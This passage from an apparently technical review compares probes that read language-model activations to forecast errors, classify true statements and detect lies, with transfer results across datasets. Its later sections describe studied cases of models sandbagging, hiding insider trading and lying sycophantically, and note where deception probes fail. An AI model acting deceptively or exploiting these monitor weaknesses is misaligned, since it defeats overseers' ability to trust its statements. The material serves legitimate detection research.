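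This would explain why TriviaQA gave the best transfer overall. It covers many subjects, so a cue such as the date of the Games has little effect on its average. But the directions would also be nearly orthogonal if the datasets had no signal in common, so the angles alone can't show whether they share one. The transfer scores are better evidence that trivia, cities, people and simple arithmetic share a signal.

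That shared signal looks like confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and these replies scored lowest on the trivia direction, below ordinary wrong answers. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. A well-known name seems to raise the score even when the model gets the year wrong.

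### Less favourable results on questions of fact

Results are less encouraging for other models and question sets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests correctness probes on three small models, each across three question sets, and measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama, this margin was 18.9 percentage points on the training dataset and 15.2 on the others. Gemma's probe had the largest margin of the three on the training dataset, but both Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse on average than the constant guess on new datasets. The margin on the training dataset therefore did not predict which model's probe would transfer.

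Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, studied one model, Gemma-3-4B, in more detail. They used nine sets of medical questions, from licensing exams to patient forums, and five reading-comprehension sets whose prompts include a passage containing the answer. The probes forecast errors from the last token of the prompt.

| Training and test | Medical | Reading comprehension |
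|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One dataset, tested on another of the same kind | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets of the same kind, tested on the one left out | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| All datasets of the other kind | 0.489 | 0.500 |

Training on several datasets made up for the loss within each kind of task but not across kinds, where the average was at chance. The individual medical results are noisy, because another language model graded the answers and three of the medical test sets contained only 8 to 10 errors. Still, the average is hard to reconcile with a single confidence direction for every kind of question. According to Jafar and colleagues, Duan (2026) found a similar pattern in three model families, with stronger transfer between related tasks than unrelated ones.

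Moving from medical questions to reading comprehension changes the topic, the grading rule and where the model gets the answer (from memory or from a passage), so it's hard to tell which change matters most. The forecast in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* did adjust when a relevant article appeared in the prompt, but that model was about thirteen times larger and its weights had changed during training.

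Text baselines did poorly here too. A classifier based on weighted word counts averaged about 0.58 on left-out medical sets and 0.55 on left-out reading sets. The pooled probe had a clear lead on reading comprehension, but its lead on medical questions was small enough to be due to chance until Jafar and colleagues reduced the number of features the probe could use.

### The signal in mathematics

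The GSM8K result of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is about answering word problems immediately, not about reasoning in general. Their example prompts gave only a final number, so the models had to answer without working the problems out, and they got between 11% and 44% right. When allowed to write out its working, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics can solve more than 80% of GSM8K problems.

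Correctness on GSM8K was partly predictable. Probes trained on GSM8K itself were 65 to 67% accurate for all six models, while the trivia probes were about 50% accurate. These accuracies appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so 50% is no better than always making the same prediction.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and code. The models wrote out solutions, and in most of the mathematics tests the probe predicted whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.78 on GSM8K, compared with 0.76 and 0.57 for predictions from word counts. On programming problems, probes for two Qwen coding models scored 0.90 and 0.91, only about 0.05 higher than word counts. For a third model, word counts scored slightly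 higher than the probe.

So a trivia probe can fail on mathematics even when the model's activations can be used to predict whether its answer will be correct. The clearest comparison is for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which both studies tested on GSM8K. The trivia probe scored 0.60, and the probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.78. Training data explains only part of the gap, because the model also had to answer immediately in the first study but could reason in the second.

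A forecast like this can be useful even if it doesn't transfer to very different questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of several models, then sent each MATH problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. This method matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, but only within mathematics. The table leaves out their results on AIME, a contest for strong school students, because that test has only 30 problems.

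| Model | Trained and tested on MATH | GSM8K to MATH | Trained and tested on GSM8K | MATH to GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
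| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Probes for the three ordinary Qwen models lost between 0.03 and 0.08 when transferred. The last two models are trained to reason at length, and their GSM8K probes lost 0.15 to 0.31 on MATH. Transfer in the other direction worked much better for GPT-OSS-20B. At medium and high reasoning effort, its MATH probe did at least as well on GSM8K as its GSM8K probe. This fits the explanation for TriviaQA's success, because MATH is the more varied dataset. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test transfer from mathematics to code.

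### Difficulty for people and for models

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly could be detecting how hard the question is in general, or something specific to the model, such as whether it has recalled the relevant fact. A signal of recall might transfer better to new subjects because it could work for facts of any kind, while the features that make a question hard change from subject to subject.

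Lugoloobi and colleagues used separate linear probes to predict how difficult about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition were for people and how often the model solved them. The human difficulty ratings came from item response theory, which estimates a question's difficulty from students' right and wrong answers. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

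This doesn't necessarily mean that the activations contain more information about human difficulty. The human ratings come from many students, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rate comes from five attempts per problem, and noise in the target lowers the highest correlation a probe can reach. Even so, the probe trained on the model's own success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, including many that it could solve reliably.

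To isolate what is specific to a model, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another model's activations forecast its success as well as its own do. The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage. But the models' successes and failures matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could do well on one model by forecasting another's success.

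Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now gave better forecasts than the best rival probe, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe and a perfect score. They had no advantage in mathematics. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had earlier found a similar result for trivia. It tested two models with different training data, and each gave probabilities about 6 points higher on questions that only it could answer.

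These probes seem to rely mostly on a question's general difficulty, with a small extra signal about the model's own recall of facts. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns, much of the predictive power remained for factual questions and for MATH, but not for GSM1K, a set of word problems similar to GSM8K.

That may explain why trivia probes fail on word problems. Trivia questions are often hard because they mention obscure people or places, while a word problem, such as one about selling clips to friends, is hard because of how its steps fit together. It is harder to explain this way why the probes succeed on simple arithmetic, unless large numbers affect the model's activations much as unfamiliar names do.

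### The effect of reasoning effort

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe at each setting to predict whether the model would answer correctly. From the low setting to the high one, the probes' average AUROC in mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 87% to 92%. Each probe made predictions only at its own setting, so the fall isn't a failure of transfer.

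The average combines three test sets with very different results. On MATH, AUROC stayed at about 0.85. On GSM8K it fell from 0.77 to 0.68, and on the 2025 AIME problems from 0.73 to 0.38. AIME accounts for about four-fifths of the total fall, but at high effort the model got 28 of those 30 problems right, so the AUROC of 0.38 depends on only two wrong answers. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 56 pairs, and the probe ranked 21 of them correctly.

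The same two answers account for the higher average of a small nonlinear probe at high effort, which was 0.76 compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the nonlinear probe's whole advantage came from AIME, and it was worse on both MATH and GSM8K.

The school competition problems, which aren't part of that average, are better evidence of a real decline. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 test problems. With more reasoning, the outcome may depend on steps the model hasn't yet taken when the probe reads its activations. The probe also had fewer failures to learn from at high effort. Accuracy of about 60% at low effort implies roughly 250 failures among the 640 training problems, while 84% at high effort implies only about 100.

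If the outcome depends on later reasoning steps, the probe can be run later. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probes activations during the reasoning to judge whether an intermediate answer is correct. This gives the probe more information, but by then the model has already used some of the computation that an early forecast could have saved.

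## Why truth probes fail on new kinds of statement

The trivia probes that failed on word problems had probably learned a mixture of a general signal and features of their training questions. Truth probes have the same weakness, but it is easier to study because a researcher can change one word of a sentence and know whether the new sentence is true. A probe may tell "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" and still get "Paris is not in Spain" wrong. Attempts to explain this failure led to a wider dispute over whether language models represent truth along one direction or many.

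### True and false sentences on six topics

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell made true sentences from rows in tables of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, which people then checked.

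Their probe is a nonlinear network with three hidden layers that takes the activation at the end of the sentence as input. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which stopped it from learning what true sentences about one topic look like. At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, two models from Meta. The other OPT layers gave 64 to 69%. The same network did little better than guessing (54%) when given sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model.

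The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT itself had written, reaching 64% at best. It classified about 70% of them as true, when only about half were. Using some labelled sentences of the new kind to move the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 raised accuracy to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probe was labelling any plausible-sounding sentence as true.

They also scored a short list of extra sentences, two of which were negated: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the probe correctly gave them low scores. But a probe that gives every negated sentence a low score would have passed too.

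### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and added a seventh dataset on capital cities. The probe again did well on topics left out of its training. They then negated sentences from two of the topics, for example by turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

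| Test sentences | Trained on affirmative sentences from other topics | Also trained on the affirmative versions and on negated sentences from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Five of the six original probes scored below that, but above the roughly 18% expected if the word "not" had no effect on a probe's output. In that case, the outputs would stay the same while the correct answers flipped.

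Levinstein and Herrmann concluded from the last column that the probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. That column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because only about 3% of the training data for the test on negated facts was negated (550 company sentences, added to about 16,000 affirmative ones). A probe that ignored the word "not" would have made few extra errors in training.

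Their conceptual argument does not depend on these numbers. Training a truth probe requires sentences whose labels nobody disputes, and such sentences tend to be easy to verify and widely believed. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on them as a probe for truth. More data can rule out some of these alternatives, as it can for negation. But nobody can label sentences whose truth value is unknown, and a truth probe would be most useful for those.

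Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to do without labels in 2022. It takes a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one makes both terms zero, even though it contains no information about truth. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalising the activations for affirmative and negated sentences separately. When Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, the probes at two of the three layers still averaged at least 0.97 on affirmative sentences and at most 0.04 on negated ones. Their accuracy was 50 to 57%.

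A better normalisation might hide the grammar, but consistency alone still couldn't pick out truth. The probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

### How a direction can reverse

Most of Azaria and Mitchell's true sentences mention two things that belong together, while most of their false ones mention two things that don't. A probe could therefore learn to detect close association, such as that between Beijing and China, instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark give this as a possible cause of the negation failure.

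Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +2 for a true sentence and −2 for a false one. The second is +3 if the place names are closely associated and −3 if they aren't. A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences below has the direction (4, 6), and one trained on all four sentences has the direction (4, 0). Both probes use a threshold of 0.

| Sentence | True? | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on all four |
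|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | Yes | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Beijing is in Peru | No | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
| Beijing is not in China | No | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |
| Beijing is not in Peru | Yes | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |

The affirmative probe gets both negated sentences wrong. Whether this happens depends on which entry is larger. If truth has size t and association has size a, the affirmative sentences separate along (t, a) and the negated ones along (t, −a). The cosine similarity of these directions is

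(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

When association is larger than truth, the cosine is negative and the probe scores the false negated sentence above the true one. When the two are equal, the directions are at right angles and the probe gives both negated sentences the same score. When truth is larger, the probe scores the true negated sentence higher.

Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in the LLaMA-2 models. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false sentences about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles a few layers later and lined up later still. Model size also seemed to help. The directions for sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model. In the 7B model, the activations grouped by surface features,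 such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In terms of the example, truth grows relative to association in later layers and larger models, although one family of models is not much evidence for a general rule.

The probability of the text could play the same role as association. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" is the country a language model gives the highest probability, even though it makes the sentence false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a sentence's truth and its probability was 0.85 for cities and −0.63 for negated cities. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes were accurate on translations of Spanish words, where true sentences are nearly always more probable, but worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation is negative. Probes trained on true and false sentences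 generally transferred better, so they must have used more than probability.

Training probes on sentences together with their opposites improved transfer, as we would expect from the example. Adding negated sentences about cities to the original ones helped mainly with other negated sentences. But adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" sentences also helped on datasets with quite different subjects and structures. In the two larger models, probes trained on these number comparisons were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

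Marks and Tegmark found exceptions they couldn't explain. The difference-of-means probe trained on cities and negated cities did poorly on the 70B model. They also moved the 13B model's activations along a probe's direction to make the model treat false translations as true. The direction from "larger than" alone had 71% of the maximum effect, while the direction from both kinds of comparison had 26%, even though it classified better.

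In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. Let y be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then, apart from noise,

h = centre + y·g + y·p·s

The direction g separates true statements from false ones regardless of grammar, while the direction s separates them with a sign that flips under negation. In the example, g is (2, 0) and s is (0, 3). True and false statements separate along g + s when they are affirmative and along g − s when they are negated, so a probe must be trained on both kinds to find g. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

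*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction is enough to separate true from false on facts the model knows, and that further dimensions add nothing. This seems to conflict with the finding of two directions, g and s, but both findings could be correct, because g + s looks like a single direction if all the sentences in a dataset are affirmative.

Statements can change in ways that are harder to anticipate than negation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied several kinds of truth probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's, to altered versions of familiar statements. According to its subtitle, the representations behind these probes "rely on superficial resemblance". Marks and Tegmark also accept that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial sentences.

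### Errors in answers the model wrote

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to detect whether models' own answers were correct. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and sentiment. The signal was strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at those tokens and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model answered. In mathematics the figures were 0.92 and 0.72. Much of the probes' performance therefore comes from detecting an error the model has already made, which is easier than forecasting one.

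When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, most scores were above 0.5. But they reported max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), which can't be below 0.5. A probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, is reported as 0.7. This is reasonable if the question is whether the direction carries any information, but it overstates how useful the probe would be on unlabelled data. It also means that useless probes with AUROCs scattered around 0.5 would average above 0.5. They also chose the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset, which makes transfer look better.

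The transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no training. The baseline is the lowest output score that the model gave to any token of its exact answer, on the assumption that a model is less likely to be right when it was unsure of a token. On Mistral, it had an AUROC of 0.75 for trivia and 0.71 for mathematics. The probes beat it mainly when they were transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia, or between different tests of common sense. Transfer from trivia to mathematics was an odd exception, and it worked better than transfer from mathematics to trivia.

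Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways. The comparison with the model's own output probabilities is a strong practical argument against transferred probes, since there is little reason to use one if those probabilities do as well. It is weaker evidence against a shared direction. A probe that had found a general confidence signal could transfer to every task and still not beat output probabilities, because they measure confidence too. A probe's margin over output probabilities also depends on how well they do on the task. On Winobias, a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns, they scored only 0.53 for Mistral, so even a mediocre transferred probe would seem to add something.

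Another of their experiments suggests that confidence is a large part of the signal. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 when the model gave many different answers to a question, but only 0.59 to 0.67 when it kept giving the same wrong one. This gap would be expected if the probes relied largely on confidence, because a probe that detected truth should also identify confident mistakes.

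### Seven tasks with different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) examined the probes' directions more closely in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They also used correctness as the label, and trained linear probes on seven datasets. Their main results are for probes that read Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's activations at the token that ends the answer.

| Datasets | Content | Transfer |
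|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA | General knowledge | Good within the group |
| BioASQ | Biology | Mostly poor |
| SVAMP, GSM8K | Arithmetic and word problems | Mostly poor to and from other subjects |

The seventh dataset, SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. The cosine similarity between directions was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much performance a probe lost. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so even a similarity of 0.3 would be far more than chance, and "orthogonal" describes these directions only loosely.

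Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, using a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The entries with nonzero weights are the probe's support. The sparse probes did about as well as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of probes, the supports overlapped by less than 15%, but for TriviaQA and Natural Questions they overlapped by over 30%.

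Nearly disjoint supports may mean that the probes use different information, but two probes could also use the same signal and have no entries in common. If two entries of the activation rise and fall together, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it uses.

Their tests with mixed training data are more convincing. A probe trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, even when the seventh was GSM8K and the training data included the similar SVAMP problems. In another test, they built a probe from a weighted sum of the other six directions, choosing the weights using labelled examples from the seventh task. It still did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task, so part of the useful direction could not be formed by combining the other six. A more complicated system,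 with 16 small nonlinear probes and a rule for choosing between them, was no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

A cautious threshold can reduce the number of wrong answers a probe accepts, but it also makes the probe reject many more right ones. Azizian and colleagues wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With default thresholds, it accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of right ones. A version of conformal prediction designed for multiple tasks cut these figures to 9% and 24%.

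### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specific truth directions coexist. Its main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B and begin with five kinds of statement: those true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. A linear probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

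They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again after adding a biography of a supposed expert who prefers a particular answer. The model is counted as lying if it abandons its first answer and adopts the expert's. In the paired honest case, the expert prefers the model's first answer. For the other dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, they asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then counts as a lie, because the user expects a false one.

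Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on both kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The sycophancy probe also transferred poorly to the five kinds of truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored well below chance on them, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

The labels help explain the reversal. In the expectation-inverted dataset, true statements are labeled as lies, so a probe that learned only literal truth from it would score 0 on ordinary facts. The probe scored 0.28, so it was partly doing this. The result in the other direction is more surprising. If the factual probes had still tracked literal truth after the request to be dishonest, their AUROC on this dataset would have been close to 0, but it was 0.55. The request must have changed the activations enough to hide most of what the factual probes use.

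The sycophancy data may contain a shortcut. In both the honest and the dishonest case, the model ends up agreeing with the user. The cases differ in whether the user agrees with the model's first answer. A probe could separate them by detecting whether the user seems mistaken, which would not help with plain statements of fact. That could explain why the sycophancy probe transfers badly, but not why the factual probes fail on sycophancy.

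Even so, a single linear probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this to confirm that general directions exist and that the probes trained on one domain had failed to find them.

### A shared direction or several added together

Two probes can fail on each other's data even when a single direction would work for both. In the Beijing example, the probes for affirmative and negated sentences have a cosine similarity of −0.38, and each labels true sentences false and false sentences true on the other's data. The direction (4, 0), which uses only the truth entry, classifies all four sentences correctly. The truth entry also separated the sentences in each probe's training data, but association separated them better, so neither probe found this direction.

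A probe can also succeed on every domain in its training data without finding a signal that the domains share. Suppose the signal is in a different entry of the activation for each of three tasks. True and false cases are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) in the first task, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) in the second, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) in the third. A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two tasks has the direction (1, 1, 0). It classifies both perfectly but gives every case in the third a score of 0. Adding the third task to the training data would fix that, but the probe would still give a score of 0 to every case in a fourth task whose signal was in another entry.

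Azizian and colleagues got a result similar to that of Ying and colleagues' joint probe. When they trained one probe on all seven tasks, it was only slightly worse than seven separate probes. It also performed about as well as a probe made by adding up the weights of the seven, as we would expect from the three-task example. The two groups disagree more about whether a direction assembled this way counts as a general representation of truth than about the results.

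Ying and colleagues base their truth labels in the last two rows of the table on the model's first answer, which makes it hard to say what their joint probe detects.

| Case | Label | True? | What the user expects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement of fact | Honest | Yes | Yes |
| False statement of fact | Lie | No | No |
| True statement after a request to be dishonest | Lie | Yes | No |
| False statement after a request to be dishonest | Honest | No | Yes |
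| First answer kept, user agrees with it | Honest | Yes | Yes |
| First answer dropped for the user's | Lie | No | Yes |

Neither literal truth nor the user's expectation matches the labels in every row. The model might have a more subtle representation of honesty that does. Or the probe might combine several narrower directions, as Ying and colleagues suggest to explain a test on Llama 3.1 8B. In that test, pushing activations along most of the domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction reduced it. The odds changed by only about 5% and 7% on average.

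They did find good evidence that the narrower directions exist. After removing the general directions from the activations, they could still train an accurate probe for each domain, but it performed close to chance on the others. In other experiments, they found directions that work for some groups of domains but not others. This fits the earlier studies, where probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on others but failed on mathematics.

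Leaving a whole domain out of training is the test that matters for a new situation. With six training tasks, the probes of Azizian and colleagues performed much worse in that test. Training on a larger collection of datasets may help, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, where they trained on more than 40. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as diverse as possible, but warn that a broadly trained detector could still miss a new type of deception.

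### A better measure of similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading because activations vary much more along some directions than others. The definition probe and the empirical probe transferred almost perfectly, for instance, although the cosine between most pairs of directions was close to zero. Ying and colleagues used a version that takes the variation into account:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

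Here w_A and w_B are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation entry varies and which entries vary together. For example, w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the first entry has variance 1 in the test data, the second has variance 0.001, and the two are uncorrelated, the new similarity is 0.95. The directions differ only in their weight on the second entry, which hardly changes, so the probes rank the test cases almost identically.

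This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. That undermines any argument based on ordinary angles alone, including the one in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. But the measure explains little about why probes transfer, because its formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since w_B was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, a probe that agrees with w_B will nearly always do well there too. Computing the measure also requires w_B, and therefore labels from the new domain, which one could use to test w_A directly.

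### The effect of post-training

Post-training can also change how well a truth probe transfers. In this stage, developers take a base model, which has been trained to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Ying and colleagues tested how well probes trained on every kind of truth except the ethical one transferred to sycophantic lying before and after post-training. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version.

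In two pairs of Qwen models, the decline appeared only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the probe is trained. Even the base models' score of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. Their comparison can't establish this, because the same training could have changed the behaviour and the activations separately. Tsatsos moved safety probes from base models to further-trained ones, and the probes kept almost all of their AUROC on the original prompts. But a probe can still do well on those prompts after losing some of its ability to transfer to other kinds of case.

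## Lie, deception and behaviour probes in new scenarios

The labels for lie, deception and sycophancy probes depend on what the model is doing when it makes a statement, whereas a truth probe's label depends only on the statement. For example, "This shirt isn't cotton" can be a lie in one conversation and an honest answer in another. To get examples of both, researchers usually give the model an instruction, a character to play or a reason to deceive. The set-up often distinguishes the honest examples from the deceptive ones as well as the behaviour does, so a probe may learn to recognise the set-up and fail when the behaviour arises in a different set-up.

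Changing only the topic is a weak test of whether a probe works in new situations. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie probe on a small model transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned that template.

The probes in this section all score existing text, which the probed model, another model or a researcher may have written. None of them predicts a reply before the model writes it.

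### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Many later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's training data, in which each example comes in two copies. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive person in the other. The model's reply is the same true statement in both copies, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe is a logistic regression that learns to tell the copies apart from the activations on the reply. It gets no activations from the last five tokens, so at every point it reads, the sentence could still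 end truthfully or falsely.

This training data contains no lies. The label records which instruction the model received, and researchers hope the instruction creates an intention to deceive that the probe can also detect in other situations. But the probe could separate the copies just as well by detecting a representation of "I am playing a deceptive character".

The probe was trained on simple facts but tested on much more complex scenarios. In some, Llama 3.3 70B played characters who had a reason to lie. In others, it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). The probe scored every token of the finished reply, and the scores were averaged. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

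The threshold was less dependable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of deceptive replies the probe caught. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found in *Did you lie?* that the released code didn't set the threshold as the original paper described. The paper's method averages the token scores within each ordinary, harmless reply and picks a threshold that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all these replies and picked a threshold that 1% of the tokens exceeded. With the method corrected, the share of deceptive role-play replies that the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. Pooling gives long replies more influence, so the threshold would come out too low if the highest averages belonged to short replies. The error can't have inflated the AUROC, which doesn't depend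 on a threshold.

### The same design on other models

Natarajan and colleagues trained the probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of the model's own replies. AUROC averaged 0.689. The highest score, 0.984, came from a game in which the prompt told the model to lie. The lowest, 0.374, came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they know are false. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

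Bajwa and Poesio used the same kind of training data on Llama-3.1-8B and also built probes for sycophancy and high-stakes situations. They base their conclusions only on new datasets. Each row of the table gives the probe that did best on the new dataset. The last column gives the share of positive cases that probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Behaviour | New dataset | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data | Caught |
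|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar (same reply, different situation) | 1.000 | 0.992 | Too few cases |
| Deception | Role-play (same situation, different reply) | 1.000 | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| High stakes | Real conversations | 0.993 | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 | 20.0% |

The two deception rows show how much the source of the label matters. In AI Liar, a sales assistant tells a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt isn't made of cotton. As in the training data, both versions have the same reply and only the system prompt differs. In the deceptive version, the prompt says that the shirt is cotton and that the assistant will get a high reward for selling it. A probe that detected pressure to sell would therefore do well here without detecting a lie. In the role-play set, both versions share the scenario and the replies differ, so recognising the scenario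 doesn't help a probe tell them apart.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had scored 0.964 on role-play, and Bajwa and Poesio think the larger model is the likely reason. But the test cases may have differed. Bajwa and Poesio used 742 replies, one honest and one deceptive for each scenario, while the earlier test set has 287 replies that the 70B model generated.

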